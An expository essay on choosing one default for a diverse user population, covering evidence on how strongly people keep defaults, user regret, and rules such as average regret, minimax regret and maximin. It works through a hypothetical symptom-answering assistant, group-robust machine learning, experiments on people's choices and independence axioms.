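# Aggregating user regret to choose default behaviour for a diverse population

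## Choosing one default for many users

A default is the option that takes effect when a person makes no choice. A pension plan has a contribution rate for employees who don't choose one. A television ships with one brightness setting, whatever room it ends up in. A question-answering assistant has a usual length and style of answer, which it uses until a user asks for another. In each case one setting has to serve many people who want different things, so any setting will leave some of them worse off than another would have.

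Economists, decision theorists and students of social choice have worked on how to choose one default for many users. One approach starts from each user's regret, which is decision theorists' term for how much better that user would have done with the option that suits them best. Before adding up or comparing regrets, we need to know whether people stay with defaults (if everyone switched immediately, the choice of default would hardly matter) and exactly what regret measures.

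### What a default is and what it costs to leave it

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, define a default as what happens when someone fails to choose, "whether intentionally or by neglect". Automatic pension enrolment fits this definition because an employee who does nothing ends up with a pension. Everyday usage is broader, and health services sometimes call it a default when they book patients into a flu-shot appointment. But a patient who does nothing still goes without the vaccine, so vaccination is not the default in the paper's sense.

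Users override a default, or opt out of it, when they replace it with another option for themselves. The effort, time or money this takes is the override cost. For a television, it is the minute spent finding the brightness control. For a pension, Bernheim and Mueller Gastell list learning the procedure, filling out forms and visiting the personnel office. The override cost depends partly on design. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

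In Bernheim and Mueller Gastell's model, a worker overrides the default when he thinks the benefit of moving to his ideal contribution rate is at least as large as the effort of moving. He may misjudge that benefit, because the model allows workers to give retirement too little weight relative to today's paperwork. The model also assumes that he already knows his ideal rate. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell state that their results apply where carrying out a choice takes effort, and that they leave aside the effort of deciding. For a new employee with no idea how much to save, deciding may well take more effort than carrying out the choice.

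Effort is only one of the reasons people stay put. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, use a scheme with three:

- endorsement: people read the default as advice from whoever set it, and follow it less when they distrust that party;
- ease: keeping the default takes less effort than changing it;
- endowment: people treat the default as what they already have, and judge the alternatives against it.

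The third reason is loss aversion. According to *Beyond Standard Defaults*, people give more weight to losing their present option than to an equal gain from switching.

If a well-informed user keeps the default only because switching takes effort, the default can't be worse for them than the effort of switching. A user who keeps it because it looks like expert advice could be losing much more. So a user keeping the default is only weak evidence that it suits them.

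### How strongly people keep to defaults

The best-known result comes from an American pension plan. Madrian and Shea compared employees who had to sign up with employees whom the company enrolled automatically, with a 3% contribution to a money market fund. Both groups could override their default. A year after joining, 86% of the automatically enrolled employees were taking part, against 49% of the others, according to the review *Social Care Insurance*. Later work found the same pattern at six companies in different industries.

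Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. One dataset supplied 41,952 of those participants, so the total makes the evidence look a little broader than it is. Every study compared an opt-in arrangement, where people must act to get an option, with an opt-out arrangement, where they must act to avoid it. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

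Effects varied widely around that average. In 46 datasets the default had a clear positive effect, in ten it had no statistically significant effect, and in two it drove people away from the option. Chance differences between samples account for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and seemingly worse for environmental choices. They also worked better where two trained coders judged that the design conveyed endorsement or endowment. The coders' ratings of ease did not predict how well defaults worked, but this is weak evidence that the effort of overriding a default doesn't matter, because ease hardly varied between the studies. None of them tested a change like Chile's move from a tick box to a notary.

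Journals prefer striking results, so an average of published studies can exaggerate an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with trim-and-fill, a method that uses gaps in the scatter of results to estimate what missing studies would have found. It added eight studies on the high side, which raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution about this result because a companion test for bias is unreliable when effects vary as much as these do.

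Later corrections for publication bias have reduced the estimates much more, though they cover a broader range of interventions than defaults. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a database of more than 200 publications on nudges, meaning changes to the setting of a choice that leave every option open. They averaged over several statistical models of how results are selected for publication. The estimated overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For "structure" interventions, which include defaults and other techniques, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from zero to 0.43, and the data were about equally probable whether or not there was an average effect. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the estimate for that category was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three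 to one.

In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the same database and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They made an exception to their pessimism for defaults, but they cite the meta-analysis of 58 datasets to support it, so the exception adds no independent evidence. Trim-and-fill, one of their three methods, lowered the estimate for nudges in general but had raised the estimate for defaults, which modestly favours defaults.

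Researchers also dispute what the corrected averages mean. In the database, 91% of the observed effects are positive. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction models assume a symmetric, bell-shaped spread of true effects, so a centre near zero implies many unpublished negative results. A lopsided spread, with many small positive effects and a few big ones, would fit the same data without those missing studies. Among the effects estimated to be positive, the average is 0.26 in one model and 0.44 in another. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects to averaging such different interventions at all. Maier and colleagues softened their claim in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*. They would now put "No Overall Evidence" in the title, and they describe the overall result as undecided rather than as evidence that nudges fail. They also calculate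 that after correction only 21.5% of the effects in the nudge literature exceed 0.3.

None of these corrections isolates defaults. The 2019 figure remains the most direct estimate, though it is probably somewhat too high, since better methods lowered the estimates in related research. But the pension results are large and recur across employers, so bias alone probably can't explain them.

A designer cannot assume that a default's effect will be the same size in a new setting. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one default study that researchers ran on 11 pools of participants. The effect was significant in ten of them and ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, a default that favoured the desired behaviour had an advantage when people decided quickly, but a trivial advantage or none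 when they took longer. Users who never stop to consider a setting are therefore the most likely to keep the default.

### From Savage's table to user regret

Regret came into decision theory as a way of choosing when nobody knows how the world will turn out. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging an act by how far it falls short of the best act for the circumstances that arise. His procedure uses a table of payoffs, with a row for each act and a column for each state of the world. An act's regret in a given state is the largest payoff in that column minus the act's own payoff.

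Suppose an investor can buy stocks, buy bonds or leave the money in the money market. The regret for each option is the best return available under the same change in interest rates minus that option's return. If rates fall, the three return 12, 8 and 1, so the regrets are 0, 4 and 11. If rates rise, they return −4, −2 and 3, so the regrets are 7, 5 and 0. The money market has high regret when rates fall because stocks would have returned 12, and no regret when rates rise because neither alternative would have done better.

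To apply the table to defaults, put users in place of states. Rows are now the options that could serve as the default, columns are users or groups of like-minded users, and each cell holds the value of that option to that user. The regret of user *i* under default *d* is

r_i(d) = max over a in M of u_i(a), minus u_i(d)

where u_i(a) is the value of option *a* to user *i*, and M is the menu, the set of alternatives against which regret is measured. In words, user regret is the value to a user of the best option on the menu minus the value to that user of the default.

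If the default is itself on the menu, regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no option on the menu would have served the user better. Adding the same amount to all of a user's values does not change their regret, because the amount cancels in the subtraction. A user who is generally cheerful therefore does not have less regret for that reason. Doubling all of a user's values doubles their regret, so comparing regret between users requires their values to be on a common scale. Adding a better option to the menu can increase regret even though the default has not changed.

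The table also means something different when its columns represent users instead of states. In Savage's version, only one state occurs, so the investor faces either rising or falling rates and the regrets in the other columns never happen. In the user version, all the columns apply at once, each to different people. Each column's weight is a share of the population rather than a probability. An investor who learned the future could pick the best act and have no regret, but a designer who learned every user's preferences would still have to pick one row for all of them.

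### A small example

Suppose an assistant that answers questions about symptoms could by default give a short direct answer (option A), an answer in plain language (B) or a full explanation (C). Its users fall into three groups, and everyone in a group has the same preferences. The values below are invented and use one scale for all three groups.

| Value of the option | Group 1 (50% of users) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (20%) |
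| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short direct answer | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| B: plain-language answer | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C: full explanation | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Best on the menu | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Option C is the best for group 2, worth 7. Option A is worth 2 to that group, so the group's regret under A is 7 − 2 = 5. The same subtraction in every cell gives the regret table.

| User regret under the default | Group 1 (50%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (20%) |
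| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short direct answer | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| B: plain-language answer | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| C: full explanation | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Each option is best for exactly one group and leaves the other two with some regret, so the designer cannot rule out any option as worse than another for everybody. Choosing a default therefore requires a rule for combining the table's columns, and rules differ in how they weigh a large loss to a few people against a small loss to many.

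The figures apply only to users who stay with the default. A member of group 2 who is given option A and asks for a full explanation recovers the 5 points, minus something for the effort of asking.

### What user regret leaves out

A user can have no regret and still have low welfare, meaning that they are badly off in absolute terms. Under option C, group 1 gets a value of 6 and has a regret of 4. Under option B, group 3 gets a value of only 3 but has no regret, because 3 is the most it can get from any of these options. Group 3 is worse off than group 1 despite having less regret. A designer who looks only at regret will not notice that all three options serve group 3 badly and that it needs a fourth.

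Dissatisfaction is also different from regret. Suppose group 2 has only ever come across options A and B, which it values at 2 and 4. With B as the default, it gets the better of the two and may be content, even though its regret against the full menu is 3. Conversely, members of group 3 may rightly complain that option B does little for them, but their regret is zero if no other option on the menu would do more. Complaints and ratings show how people feel about what they got. Measuring regret also requires knowing what else they could have had and what it would have been worth to them.

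Regret in the ordinary sense is the unpleasant feeling of having chosen wrongly. In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed economic models in which people foresee this feeling and choose so as to avoid it. In these models, the value of an outcome depends partly on how it compares with what another choice would have brought. This approach, called regret theory, explains some behaviour that standard expected-utility theory cannot, but it allows a person to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

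The feeling of regret can differ considerably from the measured loss. Suppose someone can choose either $40 for certain or a coin toss that pays $100 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. A person who takes the $40 will usually never see the coin tossed, and so never learns whether there was anything to regret. People also misjudge the feeling in advance. Commuters expected to mind missing a train by one minute more than missing it by five, but those who actually missed one minded both equally, and less than predicted. User regret as defined above is a difference between two values, so it exists even if the user never finds out about it or never made a decision. Someone who never opened the settings page has made no choice to feel bad about, but may still be losing 5 points on every answer.

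The last confusion is between the designer's regret and the users' regret. A designer has a social objective, such as the highest average value across all users, and may fall short of it by not knowing what users want. That shortfall is the designer's regret. In the example, the designer knows every value in the table, so a designer who picks the option that best meets the objective has zero regret, whatever the objective is, but two of the three groups still have regret.

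## Adding up regret across users

The simplest way to combine regrets is to average them, weighting each group by its share of the population. In the symptom assistant example, option A has an average regret of 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.9, compared with 3.9 for option B and 2.2 for option C. A designer who wants the lowest average regret therefore picks A, the short direct answer.

### Average regret and average value

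That designer would have picked A without working out anyone's regret. Let w_i be the share of the population in group *i*. The average regret of default *d* is then

Σ w_i [max over a in M of u_i(a) − u_i(d)] = Σ w_i [max over a in M of u_i(a)] − Σ w_i u_i(d)

The first sum on the right is the average value users would get if each had their own best option. It doesn't contain *d*, so it is the same for every default. The second sum is the average value of the default. Average regret is therefore a constant minus average value, so the default with the lowest average regret also has the highest average value. In the example, the constant is 7.7. The average values of A, B and C are 5.8, 3.8 and 5.5, and subtracting them from 7.7 gives back their average regrets of 1.9, 3.9 and 2.2.

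The proof requires each user's menu to stay the same whichever option becomes the default. It would fail if making C the default also removed A from the settings page. Different users can have different menus, though. Adding an alternative raises the average regret of every existing default by the same amount.

So a designer who cares only about the average doesn't need to know anyone's best option. Randomly giving some users A and others C, and measuring how much value they get, is enough to estimate the difference in average regret. The level of average regret is still useful, because it measures how much users could gain from an adjustable assistant. Under option A, users would gain 1.9 on average if each of them had their best option instead.

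The same reasoning applies to any weighted sum of regrets, including one that gives some groups more weight than their share of users. Regret becomes a distinct criterion only under a non-linear rule, where the effect of an extra point of regret can depend on how large the user's regret already is or how it compares with other people's. For example, squaring each regret before averaging gives 8.3 for A, 20.7 for B and 8.2 for C. C narrowly overtakes A because group 2's regret of 5 under A now counts as 25.

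### Two versions of the worst case

Two better-known non-linear rules depend only on the user who does worst under each option. Minimax regret picks the option that minimizes the largest regret of any user. Maximin picks the option that gives the worst-off user the highest value, so it compares values rather than regret.

| Default | Average regret | Largest regret | Lowest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
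| A: short direct answer | 1.9 | 5 (group 2) | 1 (group 3) |
| B: plain-language answer | 3.9 | 6 (group 1) | 3 (group 3) |
| C: full explanation | 2.2 | 4 (group 1) | 2 (group 3) |

A has the lowest average regret mainly because half the users are in group 1, which loses 4 points if it gets C instead. The margin is small, and C would have the lowest average regret if group 2 grew to more than a third of users while group 3 stayed at 20%.

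Minimax regret picks C regardless of group sizes, because the largest loss is 4 under C, 5 under A and 6 under B.

Maximin selects B because group 3 is the worst-off group under all three options and prefers B. Choosing B over C raises group 3's value from 2 to 3, but lowers the value for each member of group 1 by 2 points and for each member of group 2 by 3 points.

Group 3 has no such influence on minimax regret. No option on the list serves it well, so its regret is small under every option, and some other group's regret is always larger. Without group 3 in the table, minimax regret would still pick C, while maximin would switch from B to C. The same happens if all of group 3's values rise by 10 for reasons unrelated to the assistant, because group 3 is then no longer the worst off.

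The two rules therefore differ only because some users' best options are worth more than others'. If everyone's best option had the same value, the largest regret would be that value minus the lowest value in the population, so the rules would always agree.

A defender of maximin can argue that a point matters more to people who have little. That is a good reason to care about group 3, but a weaker reason to choose B, because B gives group 3 only one more point than C does. The fourth option that group 3 needs might help it far more, without making anyone else worse off if the other groups kept their default.

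### Between the average and the worst case

A designer may find that the average gives too little weight to large losses and that the worst case gives too much weight to a few people. One compromise is to average only the largest regrets under each default, with the designer choosing what share of users to include. The same method is used in finance to measure the risk of large losses. With a share of 100%, the result is ordinary average regret, and as the share shrinks, it approaches the largest regret.

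In the example, the worst-off 40% of users have an average regret of 4.25 under A and 4 under C, so C is better. For the worst-off half, the average falls to 3.8 under A but stays at 4 under C, so A is better. The better option changes from C to A at 45%. Applied to values instead of regret, the method picks B for shares below 30%, C for shares between 30% and 90%, and A above that. Choosing the share means deciding how much priority to give to the people who do badly, which the mathematics does not determine.

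Leximin is closer to the worst-case rules. It first compares the worst-off users under each option. If they are equally badly off, it compares the next worst off, and so on until there is a difference. Suppose an option D gives group 2 only 3 points but is otherwise the same as C. The largest regret is 4 under both options, so minimax regret ranks them equally, even though D is worse for group 2 and better for nobody. The lexicographic version of minimax regret compares users' regrets in order from largest to smallest and ranks C higher, because fewer users have a regret of 4 under C.

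The choice of rule often makes no difference. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares adding up people's values with multiplying them together, a method that penalises options leaving anyone with very little. In one set of 19,657 generated scenarios, each with three equally large groups, three proposals and three possible values, the sum and the product ranked different proposals first in only 162 cases, or 0.8%. In another set, they did so about 17% of the time. It therefore makes sense to check whether one default comes out best under several rules before arguing about which rule is right.

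### The argument from complaints

The main moral argument for minimax regret comes from contractualism, a family of theories in which a decision has to be justifiable to each person it affects. T. M. Scanlon's 1982 essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* is a standard source. Applied to defaults, the argument has four premises:

1. The designer owes a justification to each user individually, and not just to the population as a whole.
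2. A user's complaint against a default is what they lose by it, compared with an alternative the designer could have chosen.
3. The larger the loss, the stronger the complaint, and nothing else affects its strength.
4. Different people's complaints don't add up. The designer compares them in pairs, one person's against another's.

The designer should therefore choose the default that makes the strongest complaint from any user as weak as possible. If each user's complaint is their loss relative to their own best option, it is the same as their regret, and the rule is minimax regret.

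Measuring regret from each user's own best option needs some defence, because users could also complain by comparison with whichever rival default is under discussion. In the example, C wins either way. Between A and C, group 2 loses 5 if the designer chooses A, and group 1 loses 4 if the designer chooses C. Between B and C, the largest loss is 3 under B and 1 under C. But head-to-head comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose one user values X, Z and Y at 6, 3 and 0, a second values Y, X and Z at 6, 3 and 0, and a third values Z, Y and X at 6, 3 and 0. X beats Y, because choosing Y makes one user lose 6, while choosing X makes nobody lose more than 3. For the same reason, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Measured from each user's best option, the largest regret is 6 for every option, so all three tie.

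In Scanlon's essay, the force of a person's complaint depends both on how much better they would do under an alternative and on how bad their position is in absolute terms. His view therefore lies between minimax regret and maximin. A designer who agreed with him could give extra weight to group 3's losses, but B would become a better choice than C only if each point lost by group 3 counted more than six times as much as a point lost by group 1.

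Savage had already applied minimax regret to a group of people in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The group must act together, and its members want the same outcomes but disagree about how likely those outcomes are. Each member uses their own probabilities to work out the regret of every act, and the group chooses the act whose largest regret for any member is smallest. If that regret is small, no member has to regard the decision as a serious mistake. Because the members disagree about facts, evidence could eventually show that some of them were wrong. But users who want different kinds of answer may all be right about what suits them, so a designer can't expect their disagreement to go away.

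### Numbers and vetoes

Savage saw that his group rule was undemocratic, because an opinion has the same influence however many members hold it. The same objection applies to users. Suppose 990 of an assistant's 1,000 users belong to group 1 and ten belong to group 2. Each user in group 2 loses 5 points under option A, and each user in group 1 loses 4 points under option C. Minimax regret still selects C, for a total loss of 3,960 points rather than 50.

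Contractualists object to adding up regret because no single person experiences the total. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon describes a worker in a television transmitter room who is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Most readers agree that he should be rescued at once, however many viewers there are, which is hard to justify with a rule that adds up everyone's enjoyment.

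The example supports ignoring numbers when one person's loss is severe and everyone else's is trivial, but it doesn't help much with 990 losses of 4 against ten losses of 5. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, as the lexicographic rule does, but 5 and 4 are not a tie. Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) defends a middle position, in which claims add up only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim. On that view the transmitter worker comes first, but option A wins when the losses are 4 and 5. That seems the better result for ordinary defaults, where the losses on both sides are usually similar in size. The complaint argument is stronger where a default could seriously harm a few users, for instance if a short answer about symptoms left out a warning they needed.

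A related objection to minimax regret is that a single extreme user can determine the default for everyone. Suppose one user among a million values option B at 50 and options A and C at 0. This user's regret under A or C is 50, far above anyone else's, so minimax regret makes B the default for everyone.

Maximin also lets one person control the choice, but that person can be someone who is miserable whatever happens, even if the options barely differ for them. Under minimax regret, the person must have a great deal at stake. A contractualist may accept that, since a loss of 50 is much worse for the person who bears it than a loss of 4. But in practice the largest of a million estimated regrets is quite likely to be a data error. Averaging over the 1% of users with the highest regret removes most of this danger. Under C, that group contains the extreme user and 9,999 people with a regret of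 4, so its average regret is about 4.005. Under B the average is 6, so this rule chooses C.

### Training one model for many groups

Machine learning researchers face a similar choice when one model has to make predictions for several groups, such as patients at different hospitals. The model corresponds to the default, and each group's loss is the average size of the model's errors on that group's data. Standard training minimises the average loss over all the data. Worst-group training, usually called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the highest group loss, so it is a form of maximin.

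Some groups are hard to predict whatever the model does, because their outcomes are partly random or their records leave out important information. They are in the same position as group 3, and worst-group training focuses on them even when it can do little to help them. Minimax-regret training first subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss that any available model could achieve for that group. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* that this subtraction has no effect on standard training, since it only lowers the average by a constant, which is also why average regret and average value are equivalent.

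*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gave an early example of how the two methods can lead to different choices. A model must use one number, either 0.3 or 0.6, to predict data from two sources. The first source always produces 0.1. The second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even its best possible prediction, 0.5, has an average squared error of 0.25.

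| Squared error | Steady source | Random source | Largest error | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Predict 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Worst-group training picks 0.6, which improves the prediction for the random source by 0.03 but worsens it for the steady source by 0.21. Minimax-regret training picks 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case that favours worst-group training over minimax regret. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, and another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second model is much better for the second group and almost as good for the first. A third model, with losses of 0 and 1, is the worst for the second group but the best for the first, so the first group's regret is measured against it. The largest regrets of the first two models are then 0.5 and just over 0.5, and minimax regret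 picks the first model. Worst-group training picks the second, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. Minimax regret compares only each model's largest regret, so a tiny difference for one group can outweigh a large difference for another. Average regret would also have picked the second model.

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows when worst-group training ends up fitting only one group. In linear regression, this happens if a group has the highest loss even when every group uses the model that is best for it. The symptom assistant meets the same condition because option B is best for group 3 but still leaves group 3 worse off than the others. Maximin can therefore do no better than B.

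Minimax-regret training collapses in this way only if the groups all need the same model. If the groups' input data vary in the same way, the solution is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the groups' best models. For a one-dimensional setting such as screen brightness, with losses that grow with the square of the distance, this is the midpoint between the two most extreme groups. The midpoint doesn't move however many users lie near one end, so the objection about numbers applies again.

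Simulations and formal results both show that the subtraction removes the influence of noise. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) prove in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that changing the noise in any group leaves the minimax-regret solution unchanged, provided the available models include the correct one for each group. Mo and colleagues trained four methods on 100 simulated groups and tested them on 10,000 new ones. As the noise became more uneven, the largest regret rose substantially under worst-group training and stayed roughly level under the other three methods.

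A theorem in Freni and colleagues gives another reason for minimax regret, one that doesn't depend on complaints. Applied to defaults, it concerns a designer who wants the highest average value but has no idea how large each group is. The designer's regret for a given mix of users is the average value of the best single default for that mix minus the average value of the chosen one. This regret is greatest when the whole population belongs to one group, where it equals that group's user regret. Minimising the designer's largest possible regret therefore leads to the same default as minimax regret over users. If the designer instead maximises the lowest possible average value, the worst mix is again a single group because, as *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) points out, average loss is linear in the mix. The result is then maximin. Neither argument applies to a designer who knows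 the group sizes, and even a rough idea of them may rule out the most extreme mixes.

Results on real data are mixed. Mo and colleagues predicted how long transplanted kidneys would last, using records of 41,799 patients from 100 American transplant centres. On the original data, all four methods had similar largest regrets, with standard training slightly ahead. The researchers then altered one centre's data. Adding random noise to its outcomes quickly made worst-group training perform worse, and changing how its patients' characteristics related to their outcomes made standard training perform much worse. Minimax-regret training did at least as well as the others throughout these tests, but the alterations made the centres differ more than they actually did.

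Konti and colleagues tested a minimax-regret method on patients who had undergone different medical tests. In an American health survey of 17,005 adults, the groups had similar lowest achievable losses, and worst-group training on the information they shared gave a lower worst-group loss than the minimax-regret method (0.523 against 0.548). The researchers then gave each group entirely different information, which made the achievable losses differ more. The minimax-regret method then had a largest regret of 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for the other methods. It also differed from them in other ways, so some of the gain may not come from using regret.

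On data from four heart hospitals, again with no information in common, the same method did worse than its rivals, with a largest regret of 0.219 against 0.178 to 0.201. Konti and colleagues suspect that they had poor estimates of what was achievable at the smallest hospitals, although another component of the method may also have contributed. One hospital had only 123 patients, and a correction for uncertainty cut the estimate of its lowest achievable loss from 0.237 to 0.027. An estimate that is too low makes a group seem to have far more to gain than it does, so training gives that group too much weight. A designer who chooses a default by minimax regret runs the same risk with any small group whose best option is uncertain. Average regret avoids the problem because the value of the best option cancels out when defaults are compared.

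### Which rule people choose

We can select a rule by philosophical argument or by asking people. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked participants to choose a drink for a hotel manager to serve to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, and every participant saw 20 tables. The task had five versions, each with 33 to 36 Americans recruited online. The manager was a human or a robot, and in some versions the robot's guests were friends or strangers. In the last version, the participant was one of the guests but didn't know which.

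A statistical model then estimated which of four rules best described each participant's choices: maximin, the largest total, the highest value for any one guest, or the most equal values.

| Percentage of participants best described by each rule | Maximin | Largest total | Highest single value | Most equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human manager | 83 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Robot manager | 63 | 17 | 14 | 6 |
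| Robot serving friends | 83 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Robot serving strangers | 71 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Participant is an unknown guest | 48 | 18 | 27 | 6 |

Maximin came first in every version. Choosing the largest total, which for a fixed pair of guests is the same as choosing the lowest average regret, described few participants' choices. It did better when participants were to receive a drink themselves, and by one measure it fitted their choices slightly better than maximin. Some of them seemed to treat the task as a gamble, and one said that "one of us might as well be very happy". But the overall differences between versions were not statistically significant, so this shift is only suggestive.

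In a second experiment, participants chose two or three drinks in a row for the same guests. Maximin fitted their choices best when applied to each guest's total enjoyment over the whole series, describing 87% of participants who chose two drinks and 71% of those who chose three. Participants apparently accepted a poor drink for one guest if a later drink made up for it. In a third experiment, participants saw these totals directly instead of having to add them up, and maximin described 90% and 83% of them, respectively.

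Gates and colleagues didn't include minimax regret among their rules, so the study can't show that people prefer maximin to it. The two rules choose the same drink whenever the guests' favourites are worth the same amount, and some participants the model classed as following maximin may have been trying to avoid a large loss. To tell the rules apart, an experiment would need a guest like group 3, who dislikes everything on offer. Participants also chose for only two guests, so they never had to weigh a small loss for many people against a larger loss for one. Other experiments don't agree on a single rule either. In one pair of experiments that Gates and colleagues review, economics students chose the largest total far more often than students of other subjects.

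## Which alternatives regret is measured against

No option on the symptom assistant's list is worth more than 3 points to group 3. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that group 3's members speak little English and that an answer in their first language, option D, would be worth 10 to them. (D no longer refers to the slightly worse version of C.) The other groups can't read that language, so D is worth 0 to them. Adding D raises the value of group 3's best option from 3 to 10, which adds 7 points to its regret under each of the old options.

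| User regret under the default | Group 1 (50%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (20%) | Largest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short direct answer | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 |
| B: plain-language answer | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 5.3 |
| C: full explanation | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 3.6 |
| D: answer in group 3's first language | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 7.1 |

Minimax regret picked C before D was added. Now it picks B, although D ranks last and no user's value for B or C has changed. Group 3 now has the largest regret of any group under each of A, B and C, so the rule picks the one group 3 prefers, which is B. The same switch happens whenever D is worth between 8 and 13 points to group 3. Below 8, the rule still picks C, and above 13 it picks D.

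Average regret rises by 1.4 for each of the old options, so A still comes first. But a designer who reported an average regret of 1.9 under A would now have to report 3.3 for the same product and users.

### The axiom that minimax regret breaks

Many decision theorists hold that adding a new option should not change the ranking of the old ones, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who ranked C above B should still do so after the new option is added, even if she prefers it to everything else. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) studied rules for choosing under uncertainty through the axioms they satisfy. He called this axiom row adjunction, because a new option adds a row to the payoff table.

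Milnor's columns were states of the world. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, showed that several results of this kind carry over when individuals replace states. In the social version of the axiom, the ranking of B and C may depend only on how much people value B and C. Minimax regret violates this axiom because its ranking of B and C also depends on how much group 3 values D.

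Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker independence condition, given in Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006). Applied to users, the condition is that a new option can change the ranking only if it is strictly better than all the existing options for somebody. Adding an option worth 9, 6 and 3 to the three groups would therefore not change the ranking, but adding D can, because group 3 clearly prefers it to the others. Puppe and Schlag prove that minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies this condition, a second independence condition and some standard axioms. If the full independence axiom replaces the weaker one and the second condition is relaxed, the only rule left is maximin.

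In Milnor's version, the second condition for minimax regret is that adding the same amount to every value in one column doesn't change how the options rank. Maximin fails this condition, so a designer who prefers maximin because it ignores options nobody will get has to accept that its rankings can depend on how well off people are for reasons unrelated to the choice.

Both of Puppe and Schlag's proofs require the groups' possible values to overlap. If the best conceivable answer for group 3 were worth less than the worst conceivable answer for group 1, the same axioms would allow a rule that ignored one of the groups. Puppe and Schlag also describe maximin joy, a rule that measures how far each user is above their worst option instead of how far below their best, and picks the option whose smallest gain is largest. This rule doesn't avoid the problem, since in the example it picks C when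 D is unavailable and B when D is available.

Averaging satisfies both row adjunction and Milnor's condition on added amounts, but it fails column duplication, the axiom that adding a copy of an existing column makes no difference. This axiom is attractive when the columns are states of the world, because someone who has no idea how likely the states are could divide them up in any number of ways. But when the columns are users, the earlier objection about numbers applies to it.

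*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a short proof that helps show where the problem arises. Here is the proof with users in place of states.

| Value of the option | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Option X gives 2 to user 1 and 1 to user 2, and option Y does the reverse, so a rule that treats users alike must rank X and Y equally. User 3 gets the same as user 2 from both options, so by column duplication X and Y still tie when user 3 is added. By the independence axiom, they also tie when Z is available. Y and Z tie as well, because swapping users 1 and 3 turns one into the other. So X ties with Z. But Z is better than X for user 2 and no worse for anyone, so any sensible rule should prefer Z.

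These conditions cannot all be kept, and Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule for decisions under ignorance depends on how we divide up the states. This is a problem because that division seems arbitrary, but it is much less of a problem when the rule is applied to users, since they are already separate people and two who want Y outnumber one who wants X. Someone choosing a default therefore has good reason to give up column duplication, and can then keep the independence axiom by using averages.

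Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of the independence axiom as the behavioural sign of ambiguity, uncertainty that a person can't express as definite probabilities. By analogy, a designer of defaults who gives each group a fixed weight and adds up regrets never violates the axiom. Violations arise when the designer has no fixed weights, either because they don't know the group sizes or because they refuse to trade one person's loss against another's.

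### Steering the result

The practical objection is that whoever writes the menu can steer the choice. C wins when only A, B and C are listed, but B wins if D is added. A designer who wants A can leave out D and list E, an even shorter answer worth 12 to group 1 and nothing to anyone else. Group 1's regret is then 2 under A, 8 under B and 6 under C, while the other groups' regrets for these options are the same as with the original three-option menu. The largest regrets are 5 for A, 8 for B, 6 for C and 7 for E, so A wins. The designer can therefore make any of the three original options the default without ever supplying D or E to anybody.

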